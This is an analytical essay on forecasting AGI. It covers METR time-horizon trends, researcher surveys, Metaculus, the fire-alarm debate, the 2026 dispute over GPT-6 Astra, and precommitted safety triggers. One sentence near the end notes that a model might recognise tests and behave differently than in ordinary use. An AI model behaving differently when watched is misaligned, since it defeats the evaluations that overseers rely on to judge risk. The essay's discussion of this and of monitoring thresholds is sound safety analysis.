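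Slower growth in total compute would delay the later dates most. Suppose the horizon doubles whenever effective compute grows by a fixed factor. If growth in training compute fell from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 5.2. If this happened at the start of 2028, a forecast of a one-year horizon in May 2028 would slip by only two months. The December 2029 forecast, which assumes the horizon doubles every seven months, would slip by ten. The delay would be longer if having less compute for experiments also slowed algorithmic progress. Slower growth in compute and in the research workforce is one reason AI Futures Project forecasts have such long tails.

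Feedback may limit progress more than compute does. A task lasting a working month gives a model one success or failure to learn from, whereas the same work split into one-hour tasks gives 167. Many long projects also have no clear test of success. Halstead raises the possibility that unreliable judgement or poor alignment with human intentions could hold back an automated coder even if its technical skills kept improving.

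More horizon measurements would only slowly show which of the three curves in the table is right. After one year, the curves give horizons of about 580, 400 and 320 hours. The highest is 1.8 times the lowest, and a systematic error in human timings could produce a larger difference, a factor of 2.3. Past data are also limited. METR's first estimate of faster growth from 2024 used only six models. For the period since 2023, Metavert reports a doubling time of 129 days, with a confidence interval from 104 to 158. That interval covers only the growth rate, and detecting a change in that rate takes more data than estimating it.

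Comparing the horizon with its likely causes would be more informative. If doubling times kept shrinking over several generations of models while compute and staff grew at their usual pace, that would suggest compounding. If doubling times lengthened when growth in compute slowed, compute would be the likely limit. If they lengthened while compute kept growing, data or feedback would be better explanations. Regular figures on real work, such as OpenAI's, would show whether a change in the trend extends beyond tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI has published figures for only two months, which is too few to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

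### What a good fit cannot show

The level said to correspond to AGI is the hardest of the four choices to check. A trend line fits METR's data equally well whether the forecaster requires a month, a year or three years, so the fit can't show which level is right. No model in the data has reached a year, and perhaps none has reached a month, so nobody has seen what a system with a one-year horizon can do.

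Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection soon after METR introduced its chart. Many readers had taken the chart to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years, but METR had projected only that models would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. In the example above, models reach that horizon in 2027 at either growth rate, but the earlier date doesn't make one month the right threshold for AGI.

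Forecasters can test the link between horizons and jobs at shorter horizons. They could write down what a model with a 40-hour horizon should be able to do inside a company, then check whether it can. OpenAI's figures suggest that the benchmark trend would predict this poorly, which is a reason to require a longer horizon on METR's tasks.

Agreement between methods can't show that the required level is right. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date "independently", and he became somewhat more confident. But all three methods track the same few models over the same years and feed into one simulation of effective compute, and Kokotajlo chose the required level for each. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while setting their estimates, though Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results first. They acknowledge that they may have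 been biased towards their existing views.

If each method has a typical error of 12 months and the errors are independent, averaging the three dates reduces the error to about seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 11 months. The six methods in the November update overlap at least as much, since most of them rely on evidence from Anthropic over roughly one year. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations test the core assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with events. The February 2027 date will allow an early check on the AI Futures Project.

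## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

The AI Futures Project's forecasters base each of their dates on an explicit model, but most of the hundreds or thousands of people who contribute dates to surveys and forecasting platforms have no such model. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless rate the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as one of their three most robust signals.

### Who answers

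AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, for the 2023 survey it wrote to every author it could contact from six leading publication venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Mentioning risk might have attracted people who worry about AI. The sample was still somewhat biased, because people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect human-level AI sooner. A representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

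AI Impacts collected responses to its latest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a 10% response rate and 1,580 researchers in the analysis. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The survey is therefore most likely to miss people who have seen unreleased models, and all the responses predate the models released in 2025 and 2026.

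The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Anyone can make a forecast on the platform Metaculus and revise it at any time, so its median forecasts reflect news sooner than an annual survey can.

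The panel's dates below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the Metaculus dates come from the platform's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

| Who | When asked | Question | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | As above |
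| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | As above |
| Panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | The platform's own tests |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | An easier set of tests |

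Much of the gap between 2028 and 2098 comes from differences in what people were asked to forecast. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus needs concrete, checkable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think these narrower criteria make its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

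The panel's 2050 is also later than it looks. It is the median date *if* most panellists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that a probability of 80%. Someone with exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

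A small survey from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, which puts the median answer at three to five years. Cybernews's definition required only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, an easier target than the panel's. The survey is too small to show whether researchers in general have changed their minds since 2024, but it does show that some of the disagreement is about whether AGI already exists.

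Survey results also depend on who is surveyed. At a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the 59 people who answered a question about AGI gave a median date of 2033. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its dangers, so this median is weak evidence of what other experts believe.

### What the wording does

Full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence under AI Impacts' definitions, but researchers in each of the last three surveys expected full automation to come decades after high-level machine intelligence.

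| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the researchers who get one version should be much like those who get the other, and the wording must be causing most of the gap between the "every task" and "every occupation" forecasts. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture the last job to be automated, such as surgeon or priest, whereas "every task" stays abstract. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues make it look more natural than it is by quoting an easier wording for high-level machine intelligence, in which machines carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person.

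Smaller changes in how a question is framed also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is two to three times the five-year change between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. AI Impacts can still measure change over time because it repeats nearly identical questions, but nobody knows which framing better reflects what the researchers believe.

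The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It restored the original wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two statements can differ widely, because a panellist who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The panel's AGI question similarly asks when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. This gives the question a way to resolve, but it means panellists are partly forecasting other people's opinions.

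Analysts must also choose how to pool the answers, and that choice can change the forecast date even when the answers stay the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 30%. Averaging these gives 50%, which makes 2040 the year by which AGI is as likely as not. Taking the median instead gives 30%, which puts that year later.

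A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI about an 81% chance or better of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open problem in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it about 30% or less.

### What a moving median shows

In the 2016 survey, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, 45 years away. The median was almost unchanged at 2060 in 2022, then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the 2024 survey, 18 years away.

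If AGI had the same small chance of arriving every year, each year without it would push the median forecast one year later. The researchers' median stayed near 2060 for six years, so they had come to expect faster progress. The 13-year drop that followed is harder to interpret. It came after the release of ChatGPT, but AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so a few of those years may reflect different respondents.

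A run of revisions in one direction suggests that people are updating their forecasts too slowly, because somebody who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. The researchers surveyed in 2024 might well give an earlier date today, and the Cybernews answers are consistent with that, but three revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But the platform's date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while models were improving quickly and its date for the harder target barely changed. Forecasters may have been too optimistic in 2025. The date may also have slipped because a single system has to meet several specific criteria and somebody has to verify this, which can take time however capable the models are. Not all forecast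 dates are getting earlier, then, and a platform's date can move for reasons other than a change in AI.

### Forecasts that have resolved

Older predictions of AGI have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them in 2015 and found that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. The analysis rests on a limited set of mostly informal predictions with vague targets. Still, the forecasts from the 2024 survey (18 years) and the panel (24 years) both fall within that range.

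Recent forecasts of AI progress are precise enough to check. In April 2026, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests took a person 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long that task would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

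The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's average since 2019. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been over six hours. The experts seem to have extended the older, slower trend. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at the same reliability was 2030, which implies that they expected even slower growth afterwards. GPT-6 Astra may already be close to that eight-hour horizon, if the reports of METR's November tests are right.

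Experts underestimated results on METR's tests, but not every group of forecasters has underestimated benchmark results. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for that year from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI.

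The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, by predicting progress that was too fast. It first judged that real progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. At 75%, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. Such a percentage depends heavily on which predictions are counted, and the group graded its own scenario, though it did publish a result that showed its error. Its August 2026 forecasts were too slow if METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is right.

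### Why short questions can't settle the long one

A forecaster who gives many events a 70% probability is well calibrated if about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes dozens of resolved questions. AGI will arrive at most once and hasn't yet, and even its arrival would provide little evidence about calibration. If it arrived by 2030, that would favour a forecaster who had given it a 60% chance over one who had given it 10%, by a likelihood ratio of 6. But the first forecaster could simply have made a lucky guess.

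Short-term questions are also easier to forecast. A benchmark score eight months from now is usually close to an extension of the recent trend. A date for AGI depends on whether the trend continues into a range that nobody has observed, and on what level of the trend counts as AGI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public for the end of 2026, eight months away, were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. Their median dates for the eight-hour milestone, only a little over one doubling further on, were 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. Because the forecasts for 2026 were so close, their accuracy could hardly show which group understood the longer trend.

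It is also unclear whose forecasting record should count. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the field but have little training in forecasting, while superforecasters can forecast but know less about AI, and there is no empirical basis for weighting one group's forecasts against the other's. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion.

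### Forecasters who watch the same charts

In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. His main argument for the earlier part of his range is the trend in METR's time-horizon chart. The AI Futures Project uses the same chart, and many survey respondents have probably seen it. If the chart is misleading, their forecasts will all be wrong for the same reason.

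Statisticians can express the cost of such overlap as the number of *independent* forecasters who would be equally informative:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

Here *N* is the number of forecasters and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Nobody knows *r* for AGI forecasts. If it were 0.3, the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey would provide about as much information as 3.3 independent forecasters, and surveying another 10,000 would add almost nothing. If it were 0.05, they would provide as much as about 20. A large sample gives a precise estimate of what researchers think, but not of when AGI will arrive.

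Forecasts can agree closely without being independent, as an experiment on language models shows. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models an AI Impacts question about the probability, not the date, of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 researchers, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written, including published polls. Newer models agreed even more closely, perhaps because they share more training data. Human forecasters have more varied sources, but they too read each other's numbers before choosing their own.

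A new survey is most informative when its respondents know something that isn't already in public charts. Answers from researchers who had worked with unreleased models would be more useful than another thousand from people who follow the news, although company staff have a vested interest in how close AGI appears.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon attract money and talent, which can bring AGI closer. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry planned around the trend, and companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind it.

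Forecasts and investment are hard to count as separate evidence because each can influence the other. If a widely read forecast persuades companies to buy more chips, and other forecasters then cite those purchases when they move their own dates earlier, the original forecast has helped create the evidence that appears to confirm it. Someone with a stake in AI companies could start this process on purpose. Sarma and colleagues warn that prediction markets on distant events have so little trading that a wealthy participant could shift the price.

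Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. If a prediction of AGI in 2028 alarms governments enough to restrict large training runs, and AGI arrives in 2033, the prediction is five years off but may have been right about what would have happened without the restrictions. The AI Impacts medians are conditional on science continuing undisrupted, and the AI Futures Project's latest dates are conditional on developers not deliberately slowing down, so a slowdown would not refute either. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the date changes under different policies. If forecasters published separate dates in advance for full speed and for a coordinated slowdown, observers could tell a mistaken forecast from one that people had acted on.

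## Whether the signals would be recognised in time

A forecast, or any other indicator of AGI, can change what happens only if people believe it enough to act. An accurate early sign would be of little use if everyone who saw it waited for somebody else to react.

### The fire alarm argument

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there is no "fire alarm" for AGI. He meant that nothing short of AGI itself will make it clear to everyone that AGI is close and that it is time to act.

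His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real participants sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each participant had independently had a 75% chance of reacting, someone would have reacted in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%, though eight groups is a small sample.

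The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened. Each person stays outwardly calm while checking how the others are reacting, and takes their calm as a sign of safety. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. Smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire, but when an alarm goes off, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why no AI result will have this effect. Nobody knows in advance how much general intelligence a task requires, so the first famous tasks that machines master tend to be ones that require less of it than people thought. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics could reasonably say that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky considered the Go program AlphaGo better evidence of progress because its methods were more general, but he couldn't say how many years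 before AGI such a result should come.

Even a leading expert's confidence can be a poor guide to how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples are hand-picked, and few people remember the experts who correctly said that something was far off.

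Yudkowsky also asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far away, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, and one suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about AGI did not come from any model of how the field would progress.

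He predicted that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that AI couldn't write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is. This supports his claim that every sign will be open to dispute, but not the claim that AGI is near, because people would also disagree if it were decades away.

### Acting without an alarm

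Katja Grace (2021) agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger. But she doubts that they need an alarm to act, or that real fire alarms work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace thinks alarms mainly alert people who haven't noticed a fire, and also work through the authority of whoever orders everyone out.

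She adds that societies have acted on many risks without a single decisive event. A few scientists worried that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for this idea, and several countries then banned CFCs. A few researchers also raised concerns about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Concern grew until scientists held a conference on the risks at Asilomar, although some colleagues kept objecting throughout.

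These cases show that people can act on disputed evidence, but not that they usually act in time. People eventually responded in all of them, so they can't show how often people never respond. A gradual build-up of concern works if the danger grows slowly enough, but it would work much less well if AI research sped up as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects.

Events in September 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Daily Pakistan's *'GPT Astra brings AI to Human Intelligence' as Nvidia Chief drops bombshell* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Live Science's *OpenAI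 claims we've entered the AGI era* says OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

As Grace would expect, these people spoke up without an agreed alarm. When the heads of two leading AI companies call for a slower pace, others find it less embarrassing to do the same. But as Yudkowsky would expect, there was no agreement. That same month, Jensen Huang celebrated GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI and said that another 400,000 of Nvidia's processors would soon come into use, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. People in the industry can now express concern more easily, but there is less evidence that they are willing to slow down.

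### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Neither Huang nor Greg Brockman named a test when they said AGI had arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said people would probably look back and conclude that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Altman called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the launch.

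TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second announcement of AGI that year. The first time, his standard was an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Because Huang sells AI chips and used such a low standard, he might well announce AGI whether or not a system that could do most jobs was close, so his statement has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

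ARC Prize, which had measured Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, called the model a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI.

Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust Astra's abilities were. He expected many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks. He proposed trying the model on ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. Diario TI reports that on 6 September he estimated Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria.

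| Who | Verdict on Astra | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Personally thinks it is AGI | None given |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | None given |
| ARC Prize | Real progress, but no claim of AGI | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person |
| Marcus | Not AGI | Robustness, and ten tasks chosen in 2024 |

Astra's success also left the argument about methods unresolved. Marcus has long campaigned for AI that builds explicit symbolic models of the world. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording the positions of objects and the rules that governed them. Marcus took this as vindication, but someone who believes in scaling could take it as proof that current methods were enough.

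OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. On other work-related tests that OpenAI did report, Astra scored 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows, according to Business Standard. Professionals might not score 100% on these tests either, so the figures don't show whether Astra outperforms them. But the figures do make it hard to argue that Astra's near-perfect score in the games carries over to most jobs.

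The dispute went much as Yudkowsky predicted, but people can fix part of the cause. If OpenAI and its critics had agreed on a test before the launch, they could at least have argued about whether Astra passed it. Marcus and Brundage did choose their tasks in advance, though others need not accept those tasks as a definition of AGI.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AGI is a milestone. They argue that there is no observable threshold of capability at which large effects would immediately follow, because they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and most effects would depend on that spread. A nuclear test shows at once that a bomb works, but a government or an employer could not work out from a company's announcement of AGI what to do the next day.

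According to 吴, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy similarly expects AGI to blend smoothly into existing growth, so that people may be unable to find a turning point even in hindsight. The announcements about Astra caused no obvious break in economic data, but that supports Karpathy's view only if Astra is AGI, and most of the evidence above suggests it isn't.

Some effects of AGI could occur before the wider economy adopts it. A laboratory with a system that could do its researchers' jobs could run thousands of copies at once, without finding customers or waiting for regulatory approval. METR found that Anthropic is already improving its models faster, largely because of AI, which suggests that such effects can begin before AGI. Shortages of computing power could still limit them. But if AI research did accelerate sharply, the date on which a laboratory acquired such a system would matter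 a great deal, even if nobody outside the laboratory noticed at the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against "AGI" as a label than against narrower thresholds. It is easier to test whether a model can run a research project or break into a well-defended network, and the answer has clearer consequences.

### Systems that outsiders haven't seen

Companies use some of their strongest models before anyone outside can test them. In October 2025, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as a separate category of intellectual property. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were working with an internal model that even METR's visiting researchers had not tried.

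Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and outside testers then need two months to publish their results. If time horizons double every four months, the company's best model by then has a horizon about 2.8 times the published figure (2^(6/4)). A six-month delay matters little for a forecast about 2040, but it could be the entire warning period if AI research were accelerating quickly.

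Early access for outsiders helps only if the right people get it. Marcus complains that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, saw Astra before its release. Tests can also give a late warning if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Deciding on a response beforehand

Grace points out that fire alarms are things people build. Someone decides in advance how much smoke will set one off and what everybody should do when it rings. A person who writes such a rule long before an emergency also has no reason to worry about looking frightened. Companies and policy researchers have tried several arrangements of this kind for AI:

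| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | AI doubles the speed of research | Anthropic | Stronger security and monitoring |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold | A model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself | OpenAI | Restricted access |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's panel, October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI | Independent experts | Changes to payments and rights |
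| RAND's reassessment triggers | AI completes software projects lasting several weeks, or largely automates over half of AI research | Planners | A review of long-timeline assumptions |

During the dispute over whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI said it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it limited the model's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. OpenAI could do this without settling whether Astra was generally intelligent, because the threshold concerned one specific ability. The weakness is that OpenAI both judges the model and gains from selling it.

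Anthropic's threshold for research automation involves the same conflict of interest and is harder to measure, because METR's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the company has crossed it.

The panel was meant to prevent one company from deciding alone that it had built AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that for years Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Under the October 2025 agreement, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods.

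The panel probably no longer has this role. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and says The Verge reached the same conclusion.

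When Brockman and Huang made their claims in September, there was apparently no panel to rule on them. Even if there had been, only a formal declaration by OpenAI could have started the process. The episode also shows that such an arrangement is fragile when the parties can rewrite it before anyone has used it.

RAND's triggers avoid the word "AGI" but are still imprecise. Sarma and colleagues don't say how reliably AI would have to complete projects lasting several weeks, so a model that succeeded on a quarter of them could count as meeting the trigger or as falling well short. The other trigger depends on what "substantially" automating research means. Anthropic claims that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026. That is below 50%, but the company's definition may not match RAND's.

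Such ambiguities support RAND's advice against automatic trip wires. That advice still allows triggers that require people to review their plans without dictating what they decide. The danger is that they will find the evidence disputed and wait.

Requiring stronger evidence for more expensive responses would reduce this danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a full response costs 100 units and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the threat is real. The response is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a real threat exceeds 10%. A review that costs one unit and always reaches the right answer is worthwhile above about 0.1%, because each real threat it finds saves 900 units after the cost of the response. Planners could therefore review their assumptions on weak evidence, tighten security on somewhat stronger evidence, and keep the most expensive measures for signals with high likelihood ratios.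 They would still need to write down who measures each signal, how soon a review must follow, and what happens by default if the reviewers can't agree.
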